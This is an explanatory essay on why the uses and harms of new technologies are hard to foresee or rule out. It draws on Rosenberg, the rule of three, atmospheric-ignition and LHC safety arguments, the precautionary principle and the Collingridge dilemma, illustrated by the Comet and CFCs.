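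Seven years later, engineers installed the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable. It could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable of 1966. The cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. To foresee this, the lawyers would have had to predict improvements in somebody else's invention, in a field unrelated to telephones.

This dependence on complementary inventions makes probabilities hard to combine. Suppose telephone calls by laser required three advances, and a forecaster correctly gave each a 30% chance. If the advances were independent, the chance of getting all three would be 2.7%. But an invention often prompts people to look for the missing pieces, so success with one advance might lead engineers to complete the others. The combined chance could then be close to 30%. A forecaster could therefore judge each advance correctly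 and still misjudge the combined chance by a factor of about eleven. Rosenberg says more generally that people know very little, even in retrospect, about how the different sources of uncertainty affect one another.

The timing is hard to foresee too. Electricity became cheaper after the dynamo arrived in the early 1880s, and manufacturers almost immediately began using it to make aluminium. Electric motors took much longer to spread, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around them. Only 25% of American factories used electric power in 1910, but 75% did 20 years later.

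People also tend to expect a new system only to fill gaps in the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they saw railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was unsuitable for digging. Guglielmo Marconi thought radio would carry private messages where nobody could lay a wire, chiefly to and from ships. When somebody proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because they were the only occasions when one man regularly addressed a mass public.

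*The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) describes how scientists wrongly concluded from a plausible theory that short radio waves were useful only over very short distances. After the First World War, the law therefore reserved long waves for commercial stations and left short waves to amateurs. The amateurs soon reached further than the commercial stations, because a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects short waves back to earth.

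David Sarnoff, however, did foresee broadcasting. A Russian immigrant with little education, he imagined radio bringing news and music into every household, and later built the business that did it. But a decision-maker at the time had no way to distinguish Sarnoff from all the people whose equally vivid visions were never realized.

Many inventors are trying to solve one narrow problem. British engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. Later improvements let it power textile mills, then railways and steamships, and eventually electrical generators. Frank Whittle designed the first successful turbojet, but according to Nelson, he suggested only one immediate use for it, in long-range mail planes.

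Uses of a technology outside the industry that developed it are especially hard to foresee, because the forecaster has to understand both industries. Airlines began using computers to sell seats, train pilots and choose routes. They probably saved more than $1 billion a year in fuel by combining computers with weather satellites, which can locate high-altitude winds. To foresee this in 1950, a computer expert would have needed to know about airline scheduling and about weather satellites, which did not yet exist.

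Finally, a use has to be worth paying for. Concorde flew well but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. A use's worth also depends on its rivals, old and new, so forecasting a technology's uses also requires forecasting its competitors. Between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared, shipbuilders made some of their greatest improvements to wooden sailing ships and cut the crew each ship needed by two-thirds. In the 1980s, optical fibre unexpectedly reduced the prospects of communication satellites.

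### General-purpose technologies and the number of combinations

Rosenberg's cases are mostly inventions with many uses. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use the term general-purpose technology for the few that seem to drive whole eras of economic growth, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors.

Each defining trait of these technologies matches a difficulty Rosenberg describes. Wide use means a forecaster has to understand many industries, and continuing improvement makes the early form a poor guide to later uses. Progress in such a technology also makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. This trait may be the most difficult for forecasters, because it changes what people will invent next. Before the Second World War, for example, most American universities did not teach solid-state physics.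 Within a few years of the transistor's invention, it had become the largest branch of physics, according to OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, Rosenberg's later essay on the same cases.

Listing a general technology's consequences in advance tends to fail because there are too many ways to combine it with other technologies. If people can combine a tool with any selection from *n* other technologies, there are 2^*n* possible combinations, including the tool on its own. That is 1,024 combinations with 10 other technologies and 1,048,576 with 20. An assessor who could study 100 combinations a year would need more than 10,000 years to study all the combinations with 20.

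Most of these combinations do not matter, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do. If only one in a thousand matters, the smaller set contains about one important combination and the larger set about a thousand.

The count probably overstates the difficulty, because many important uses need only one or two other technologies. There are just 210 ways to add one or two technologies from a set of 20, and an assessor could read through them all, including "laser plus optical fibre", in an afternoon. The more serious problem is that some of the other technologies don't exist yet. If only 10 of the 20 exist when the assessor starts work, there are 55 ways to add one or two, so about three-quarters of the 210 are missing.

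A large number of combinations makes a technology's uses harder to foresee when the result changes from one combination to the next, as when people use the same computer to sell airline tickets and to design wings. People also combine screws with nearly everything, but a screw does much the same job each time, so new combinations bring few surprises.

People can also predict some things about a general technology without knowing its uses. In a comment printed with Rosenberg's paper, the economist Luc Soete contrasts drug research, which involves much trial and error, with computer chip design, which progressed along a relatively straightforward path as engineers made the components smaller. Someone who extended that trend could have forecast the speed of future computers quite well while having no idea what people would do with them.

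Rosenberg suggests defining a major innovation as one that induces many further innovations and investments, and notes that this makes its impact hard to foresee. Defining power the same way would make the claim that more powerful technologies are harder to predict circular, so assessors have to rate a technology's generality at the start.

People may also get that rating wrong. In 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered." If assessors had asked him to rate the computer's range of uses, he would presumably have called it narrow, and they would have felt safe predicting its effects. So even if general technologies are less predictable, decision-makers may not know when they are dealing with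 one.

### Does uncertainty grow with the amount of change?

Kline and Rosenberg state the comparative claim more directly than anyone else in this literature. They write that, in general, "the greater the changes introduced, the greater the uncertainty". The uncertainty they mean is about how well the product will work, how the market will respond, and whether the organisation can absorb the change. They call this a strong correlation and repeat the point twice in the same chapter.

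Kline and Rosenberg use a spectrum to illustrate how uncertainty grows with the amount of change in an innovation. Changing the colour of a car's paint is at one end and involves virtually no uncertainty, while sending a man to the moon is at the other. The contrast is convincing, but two extreme cases can't show how strong the relationship is in between. Kline and Rosenberg give no data on this, such as a comparison of the amount of change in a set of innovations with the errors in earlier forecasts.

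They cite *Strategy for R&D* (Marschak, Glennan and Summers, 1967) for its examples of managers who damaged radical projects by planning them in too much detail. The book also includes a statistical study of how well early estimates predicted the actual costs of military projects, but they don't cite the book as evidence for the correlation.

There is somewhat better evidence about individual projects. Nelson reports that experienced scientists and research managers broadly agreed that uncertainty depends on the size of the advance a project seeks. A group at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military, found that cost estimates based on paper designs for aircraft and electronics were often wrong by a factor of five or more. In a study of British companies, the correlation between the estimated and actual returns on projects was only 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement.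 Neither figure compares large advances with small ones, but analysts of American weapons programmes made that comparison and found that costs grew more when a programme sought a larger technical advance.

All of this evidence is about whether a project will succeed and what it will cost or earn. Rosenberg's cases are mostly about what people will do with a technology that already works, and a technology can have one kind of uncertainty without the other. The atomic bomb was an enormous advance, and everyone knew what it was for. But in 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of five methods would be the best way to make the material for it, and the first to yield appreciable quantities was one that planners had earlier thought relatively unpromising. With the laser, the physics was settled but the uses were unknown.

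The amount of change a technology involves is also different from its power, as Kline and Rosenberg's own examples show. Shipping containers required only simple changes to ships and docks, yet they produced some of the largest productivity gains in transport since the Second World War. Even the paint colours had a large effect, helping General Motors overcome Ford's lead in the 1920s. (Ford would presumably have offered more colours too if that result had been easy to foresee, so the paint was less certain commercially than technically.) A correlation between change and uncertainty therefore supports the view that novel technologies are hard to predict, but it supports the claim about power only to the extent that powerful technologies are also novel.

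Kline and Rosenberg add that uncertainty depends strongly on how well people understand the underlying science. In 1986, engineers still designed the combustion chambers of boilers mainly by copying earlier ones that had worked, because they had no adequate theory of combustion. Boilers were neither new nor especially powerful, so this example fits the rival explanation that prediction is difficult when people don't understand the mechanism, however powerful the technology is.

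### Missed benefits and missed harms

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. Soete suspects this selection is biased, since historians may be most interested in technologies whose effects surprised people. A proper test would select major technologies by some rule other than historians' interest, and would include minor ones for comparison.

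Some evidence in the paper and in comments on it suggests that forecasts of minor products often fail too. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reports in another comment that 70% of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within 12 months. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now use them to treat more than 20 conditions. Beta-blockers have a much narrower range of uses than computers, and Rosenberg attributes the surprises in medicine largely to how complex human bodies are and how much they differ. A simple technology can therefore have unpredictable effects if people use it on something complicated.

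The bigger limitation for assessing risk is that Rosenberg's forecasters mostly missed benefits. He mentions harms only in passing, remarking that the harmful side effects of drugs have received far more public attention than their unexpected benefits. Forecasters can also predict harms that do not happen. Mokyr points out that many people in the mid-twentieth century feared governments would use new technology to gain total control over their citizens, and that the novelist Kurt Vonnegut imagined machines making human labour redundant. Neither had happened by the mid-1990s, when Mokyr was writing.

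Rosenberg's reasons apply to some harms better than to others. A harm that follows directly from what a device does is fairly easy to foresee. Anyone who knows that a laser produces an intense beam can guess that it might damage eyes, even if they know nothing about optical fibre. A harm that depends on later improvements or complementary inventions should be about as hard to foresee as a benefit that depends on them. If the harm also requires an attacker, someone has to think of the combination, make it work, and find it better than the available alternatives, much as Sony had to before it could sell the Walkman.

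Accidental harms, unlike benefits, can grow without anyone wanting them. Concorde's benefits stayed small because too few people would pay for them, but damage to the ozone layer grew as refrigerators using CFCs spread, even though nobody wanted it. Companies also pay people to search for profitable uses, but usually have less reason to search for damage that falls on others. Missed benefits are therefore an imperfect guide to accidental harms, and people who rely on them may underestimate how much harm they will fail to foresee.

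## Why larger possible harms are harder to rule out

Once somebody has thought of a harm, people still have to find out whether it could happen. They can test for a small harm by using the technology many times and counting the failures. For a very large harm, they need far more trials to be reassured, and they may not be able to risk even one trial.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a technology fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, independently of earlier uses. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can find the largest *p* that would give such a run at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

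If a device goes through 300 trials without failing, the tester can claim at most that its failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of "below one in a million" would take about three million trials without a failure. Even a perfectly safe device would leave the tester with a bound of 1% after 300 trials, so the bound is not an estimate of how often the device fails. Likewise, when AI developers say they cannot rule out a danger from their own models, as they now sometimes do, they have not necessarily found any sign of it.

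How low the failure rate has to be depends on how bad a failure is. If a regulator tolerates an expected harm of *L* deaths per use, and a failure would kill *D* people, the tolerated failure rate is *L*/*D* and the number of clean trials needed is 3*D*/*L*. With a limit of one expected death per thousand uses, the requirements are:

| Deaths in one failure | Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials needed |
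|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The trials can also cause the harm they are meant to rule out. If the true failure rate equals the tolerated rate, the trials in each row would produce three failures on average, or about three deaths in the first row and three million in the last. Testers can avoid this by working somewhere isolated or using a weaker version, but then they have to argue that the results carry over to real use.

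In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare relying on a short record without failures to calling Russian roulette safe because the gun didn't fire last time. One failure is enough to refute a claim of safety, but supporting a claim that a rare disaster cannot happen takes a very large sample.

Engineers can sometimes run fewer trials by testing parts separately. Suppose a disaster happens only if two safety systems fail at once. If each system passes 3,000 trials, the engineers can put its failure rate below one in a thousand, and the rate for both together below one in a million. This takes 6,000 trials, while testing both systems together would take three million. But it works only if the systems fail independently, and the engineers have to rely on an argument for that because the trials didn't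 test it. A single fire, for example, might destroy both systems.

### When an argument replaces the trials

If a failure could kill everyone, or the technology doesn't exist yet, an argument may be all there is. Theory can produce much smaller numbers than any feasible series of trials, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn against taking those numbers at face value. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has calculated the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the disaster happens and *A* that the argument is sound. The probability a decision-maker needs is then

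*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

Suppose the stated risk is 10^−9, there is a 10^−3 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk of disaster if it does is also 10^−3. The first term is almost exactly 10^−9, and the second is 10^−3 × 10^−3 = 10^−6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation would barely reduce the total, because even a stated risk of zero would leave it at about one in a million.

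If the stated risk were 10%, the same possibility of a flaw would make almost no difference. So the problem arises only with very low stated risks, and people usually need risks that low only when the possible harm is enormous. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths justifies more analysis, even though the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't.

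To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff have strong reasons to calculate drug doses correctly, but they get them wrong about 1–2% of the time. An argument can also rest on a wrong assumption even when its arithmetic is correct. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

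Experts can make the same mistake about what a new technology can do. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry. Leahy said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. His experience was with chemical explosives, and it gave him no reason to think that bringing two pieces of metal together could destroy a city.

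Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest part of the calculation to estimate is *P*(*X* | not *A*), the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. Most mistakes in an argument for safety do not make the world less safe. A bridge usually stands even if an engineer has miscalculated its load. If *P*(*X* | not *A*) were 10^−6 instead of 10^−3, the total risk in the example would be only about two in a billion. The thousandfold correction therefore illustrates what a flaw could do and is not a general rule.

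They answer two other objections more successfully. The first is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. That is true of risks in general, but when the stated figure is one in a billion (10^−9), almost any alternative is higher. The second is that their own argument may be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is flawed and the stated figure is right, a 10% chance that the risk is 10^−6 brings the total to about 10^−7, a hundred times the stated figure.

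A second argument can reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a 10^−3 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 10^−6, and the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. Independence is again hard to achieve, because two teams that use the same theory will both be wrong if that theory is wrong.

This gives the comparative sorting claim some of the support it lacked in the simple model of benefit and harm. Suppose a technology's benefits are worth 1,000 lives, and reviewers can show only that the probability of its worst case is at most one in a million. If the worst case is a million deaths, the expected loss is at most one life, and the technology is clearly worth having. If the worst case is eight billion deaths, the expected loss could be anything from zero to 8,000 lives, so the reviewers cannot tell whether the technology does more good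 than harm, even though they know as much about the probability as before. However, a larger worst case makes the judgment harder in this way only if benefits grow more slowly than the worst case does.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the air. The explosion could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk this "ultimate catastrophe".

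The scientists concluded from calculations that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, and in 1946 three of them set out the reasoning in a report. They found that hot air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. The margin of safety shrank as the assumed temperature rose. But by their figures, heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, while the bomb tested in July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

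Even so, the three scientists left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory. Before the first underwater test in 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman warned more generally that no human mind has enough imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory.

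In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, confirmed the conclusion when they calculated that a nuclear explosion could not spread through the atmosphere or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the ignition report, American weapons scientists seriously underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. They tested the bomb, called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, while its planners had expected 6 million, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as five to six million tons, and Ord and colleagues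 give it as four to eight million. Radioactive fallout contaminated parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The error concerned the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and a much larger blast.

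Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the theory but left out a reaction that mattered. They relate such mistakes to what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls demarcation uncertainty, or uncertainty about what to include in a problem. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

The two cases differ partly in what the scientists were trying to calculate. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so any reaction they overlooked made their answer wrong. The ignition scientists only needed to show that the danger stayed below a limit, and their margin was very wide. If the 1945 bomb had exploded with two and a half times the expected force, as Bravo did, their conclusion would still have held. A wide margin can therefore make a catastrophe easier to rule out than a much smaller error in yield. It protects less against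 a process nobody has considered, which is why the scientists mentioned other ways the air might burn.

### Particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question about particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Nobody can safely test this by experiment, but physicists can study similar collisions in nature, because high-energy particles from space, called cosmic rays, constantly hit the earth and the stars.

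In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) counted these natural trials for CERN, the European laboratory about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Over its planned life, the collider would produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the earth, so the equivalent of the whole LHC programme has already occurred about 100,000 times on the earth. It has also occurred about a billion times on the sun and about 10^31 times across the visible universe.

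The rule of three shows why evidence from the sun and other stars matters. If the only evidence were 100,000 trials on earth without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk would be 3 in 100,000 per programme. With the 6.5 billion people then alive, that would allow up to 195,000 expected deaths. The sun's billion trials would reduce this to about 20, and those of the whole universe would make it negligible.

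In these natural trials, however, a cosmic ray hits a body almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving fast, and an uncharged black hole might pass straight through the earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on and could create a black hole that moves slowly enough to stay. Physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still see the stars.

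This was the last of several arguments for safety. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once, although nobody has observed this. A black hole that somehow survived should carry an electric charge, in which case the earth would also have stopped any that formed naturally. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for any concern.

An earlier safety argument, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, had a flaw. Ord and colleagues report that the analysis took about 30 steps to put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below 2 × 10^−9 a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the earth's survival as ordinary evidence of safety. Observers will always find that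 their own planet has survived, however unlikely that was. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 10^−12 a year, a lower limit than the original analysis had given.

Ord and colleagues still considered the LHC's safety case incomplete. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and there is only a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for confidence that it was. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but one of the safety report's authors mentioned figures below 10^−40 in a talk. If Ord and colleagues are right, such a small figure is almost useless as a guide to the actual risk,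 because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument is so much larger.

The physicists' case is stronger than this calculation implies, though. Even if they had overcounted the natural trials by a factor of a billion billion, more than 10^12 would remain. Only a mistake about whether the natural collisions resemble the LHC's could undermine their case, and they had already added further arguments on that point.

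The cosmic-ray argument works because the LHC repeats what already happens in nature, but few technologies have this kind of evidence behind them. Nielsen discusses a broader argument that if some simple arrangement of matter could destroy the world, it would already have arisen by chance. He thinks this is reasonable in some respects but overlooks how slowly chance produces new arrangements. Water molecules alone can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction have occurred in billions of years, while someone who understands water well could go straight to a dangerous one. Technologies that let people build things that have never occurred in nature lack a natural record of safety, and they are often both powerful and new.

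### What to do about a harm nobody can rule out

Taleb and colleagues propose that if an action might severely harm the whole public, those who want to take it should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule is aimed at ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover, such as human extinction. They give two arguments for treating ruin differently from other harms.

First, small risks of ruin add up. If people repeatedly take a one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of disaster reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 95% after 30,000. This assumes that the exposures continue and the risk stays the same. If each exposure were half as risky as the one before, the total chance would never exceed two in 10,000.

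The second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite and even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if refusing a technology also carries a tiny chance of ruin, both choices have infinite expected harm, and comparing them this way gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero. For example, they see no need to worry that scratching one's nose will end life on earth, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years.

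They also limit the rule to harms that could spread through a whole system. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary costs and benefits, because experts have studied the risks extensively and an accident stays local. But they would apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably, breed with wild plants and enter much of the food supply.

The clean record of these crops does little to rule out a disaster. Farmers have grown them commercially for about 30 years, and if each year counts as one trial, the rule of three shows only that the risk of disaster is below 10% a year. The World Wide Web is about as old and would get nearly the same bound. Anyone who thinks the crops are more dangerous than the web therefore has to explain how they could cause a disaster. When critics question their knowledge of biology, Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody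 asks an expert on roulette whether he is a carpenter. But their classification of the crops depends on whether a modified gene would spread and persist in the wild, which is a question about biology.

Conventional risk analysis multiplies each harm by its probability, but *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* points out that probabilities are often unavailable even for technologies in use, and always unavailable for future ones with a fundamentally different structure. It suggests drawing on safety engineering. An engineer who builds a bridge to hold three times the heaviest expected load doesn't need to know how likely each overload is, and the extra strength also protects against overloads nobody thought of. The method only works if people know which quantity needs a safety margin, such as a load or, for the ignition scientists, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. With a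 very new technology, they may not know this.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials. Decision-makers often have only imprecise and contested expert judgements, and they must rely on them because doing nothing is also a choice with risks.

All these approaches face the objection that people can claim anything might cause a disaster. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm are enough to justify a ban, someone could stop any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues consider dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but nobody can describe how it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. The two possibilities cancel out,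 and people can ignore both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny.

Requiring a plausible mechanism rules out the worry about the pencil but not the worry about igniting the atmosphere, which had a mechanism that physicists could investigate. The requirement helps less when both acting and not acting could plausibly lead to disaster. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could prevent hunger, and Bostrom argued that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine deceitful, partly because policy changes such as using less maize for fuel could feed people without the risk. That may be right, but it requires comparing the alternatives, which their rule was meant to make unnecessary.

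## Why evidence of harm can arrive too late to act on

Even if nobody can foresee a technology's uses or rule out its worst effects, people could still release it, watch what happens and fix whatever goes wrong, but this works only if evidence of harm arrives while the technology is still easy to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued that the evidence often arrives after the technology has become hard to change.

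### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that people could easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Evidence of harm can arrive late because many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use. An engineer could have studied the first motor cars for years without learning that they would cause smog, which takes the exhaust of a whole city's traffic. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not work out how cars caused smog in Los Angeles until the 1950s, when much of the city already depended on them.

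Collingridge calls the control problem entrenchment. Companies have invested in factories and don't want to write them off. Users have arranged their lives around the technology, like a commuter who bought a house far from work and now needs a car. Technologies also come to depend on one another, so a new fuel may require new engines, refineries and filling stations. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

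Planners can entrench a technology just by preparing for growth. Collingridge describes how electricity planners, who fear shortages more than waste, assume that demand will rise and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because supply is plentiful, so the forecast seems right. He calls this the hedging circle. It makes investment in energy efficiency look riskier than it is, because nobody sees what demand would have been without the new power stations.

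People with a stake in a technology can also delay the evidence against it. Genus and Stirling mention the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson describes a similar argument about fisheries. When nobody knows how many fish it is safe to catch, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and fleets catch too many. So a technology's harms can remain uncertain even after it has become hard to control.

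### The Comet and chlorofluorocarbons

The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. According to an article in the digital library SolarSPELL, its makers had already put the forward fuselage through more than 16,000 pressure cycles in a water tank, equivalent to about 40,000 hours of flying.

On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the Comet's first passenger flight, a Comet crashed near Calcutta. Another broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954. Flights resumed on 23 March, before anyone had found the cause, and 16 days later a third Comet crashed near Naples. The authorities then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

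Investigators repeatedly pressurised another Comet fuselage until it failed at the corner of a squarish window, after about 3,060 cycles (Aerossurance, *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*). Stress had concentrated at the corners far more than the designers had expected, and the metal had weakened through fatigue (FAA, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*). In February 1955, a minister told Parliament that a court of inquiry had blamed fatigue for the Elba crash. The court could say only that the Naples crash might have had the same cause, because nobody could salvage that wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

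The evidence of harm therefore led to the Comet's final grounding within two years of its first passenger flight, and to an official explanation within three. But according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, finding the cause and fixing it took four years, and by the time a much-improved Comet appeared, two American jets dominated the market.

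The harm from CFCs, the refrigerants that replaced ammonia, took far longer to discover. Andrews (2024) gives the dates in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*. Industrial research on CFCs began in 1928 and led to patents by 1930, and large-scale production accelerated from the late 1930s. By 1934, scientists had established that ozone in the upper atmosphere protects life from ultraviolet radiation. But Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not propose that CFCs were destroying it until 1974, when the chemicals were already present throughout the atmosphere.

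A refrigerator that damages the ozone layer works well and does its owner no noticeable harm, so even millions of satisfied customers would have provided no evidence about ozone. A trial in one town wouldn't have helped either, because the damage depended on emissions from the whole world and happened many kilometres above the ground.

Once scientists had identified the harm, though, governments could act. They agreed in 1987 to phase out the most damaging CFCs, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and 57 years after the patents. Households depended on refrigeration but not on CFCs in particular, so manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. Andrews notes that a somewhat smaller ozone hole remains.

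### When markets correct risks

Nielsen uses the term "safety loop" for how experience of harm leads people to make a technology safer. In his account, markets do this well when harm to the customer is immediate and obvious. Passengers could see that Comet airliners crashed, so other manufacturers had a strong reason to avoid the same fault. He thinks airliners are now much safer than cars partly because even airline incidents that kill nobody get wide coverage.

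Markets handle harm badly when it is delayed, hard to measure or spread thinly over many people, or when it falls on someone other than the buyer. Nielsen thinks it is too simple to group all these cases as externalities, as economists often do, meaning harms that buyers and sellers impose on others. A smoker who falls ill after 30 years is the one harmed, yet the delay still weakens the market's response. For problems such as acid rain and the ozone hole, people have had to build special mechanisms outside the market. Economists tend to favour taxes on the harm, but Nielsen observes that many solutions have taken other forms.

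Even in the Comet's case, the market relied on public institutions. An aviation authority grounded the fleet and a court investigated the crashes, so rival manufacturers could learn from the findings. Lawsuits can also correct harm without new regulation, but Andrews points out that they typically require evidence that the harm has already happened. They are little help if that evidence takes 40 years to appear.

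Nielsen explains the difference between the two cases without mentioning power. An assessor in the 1930s would presumably have rated a passenger jet as more powerful than a new refrigerant, but people discovered the jet's faults much sooner. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but they show that evidence of harm doesn't always arrive later for more powerful technologies.

### Whether power makes the dilemma worse

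Greater power could worsen the dilemma by making a technology spread faster, especially when its harm takes a fixed time to appear. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and its harm takes ten years to appear. If the number of users doubles every two years, there will be 32,000 when the first evidence arrives. If it doubles every year, there will be about a million. Now suppose the harm occurs at random, in one use out of a million. The first case will then come after roughly the same number of uses however fast the technology spreads, so with faster adoption the evidence just arrives sooner.

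Powerful technologies also don't always spread quickly. Andrews lists features that help an innovation spread, including a clear advantage over what people already use, simplicity, and compatibility with existing equipment. A powerful technology usually has the advantage but may not be compatible, as with electric motors in older factories. Other general technologies, including recent AI systems, have reached very large numbers of people within a few years.

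Many people also tend to become dependent on a technology that has many uses. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) adds that people quickly absorb new tools into their daily lives and then expect better ones, which makes restrictions harder to impose. This kind of entrenchment depends on how many uses and users a technology has, but a technology can have enormous effects with few of either. For example, if governments dismantled their hydrogen bombs, few people would have to change their daily routines.

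Larger effects can make harm easier to detect. Suppose a product gives one user in 10,000 an illness that nobody otherwise gets. By the rule of three, 30,000 users are enough for a 95% chance of at least one case. If the product instead adds one case per 10,000 users to an illness that already affects 1% of people, researchers would need about four million users before the extra cases amounted to twice the typical random variation. The number needed is

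*n* = 4*b*/*e*²

where *b* is the ordinary rate of the illness and *e* is the extra risk. If the extra risk were ten times larger, 40,000 users would be enough. So a diffuse harm can stay hidden for a long time, but a stronger effect of the same kind shows up much sooner.

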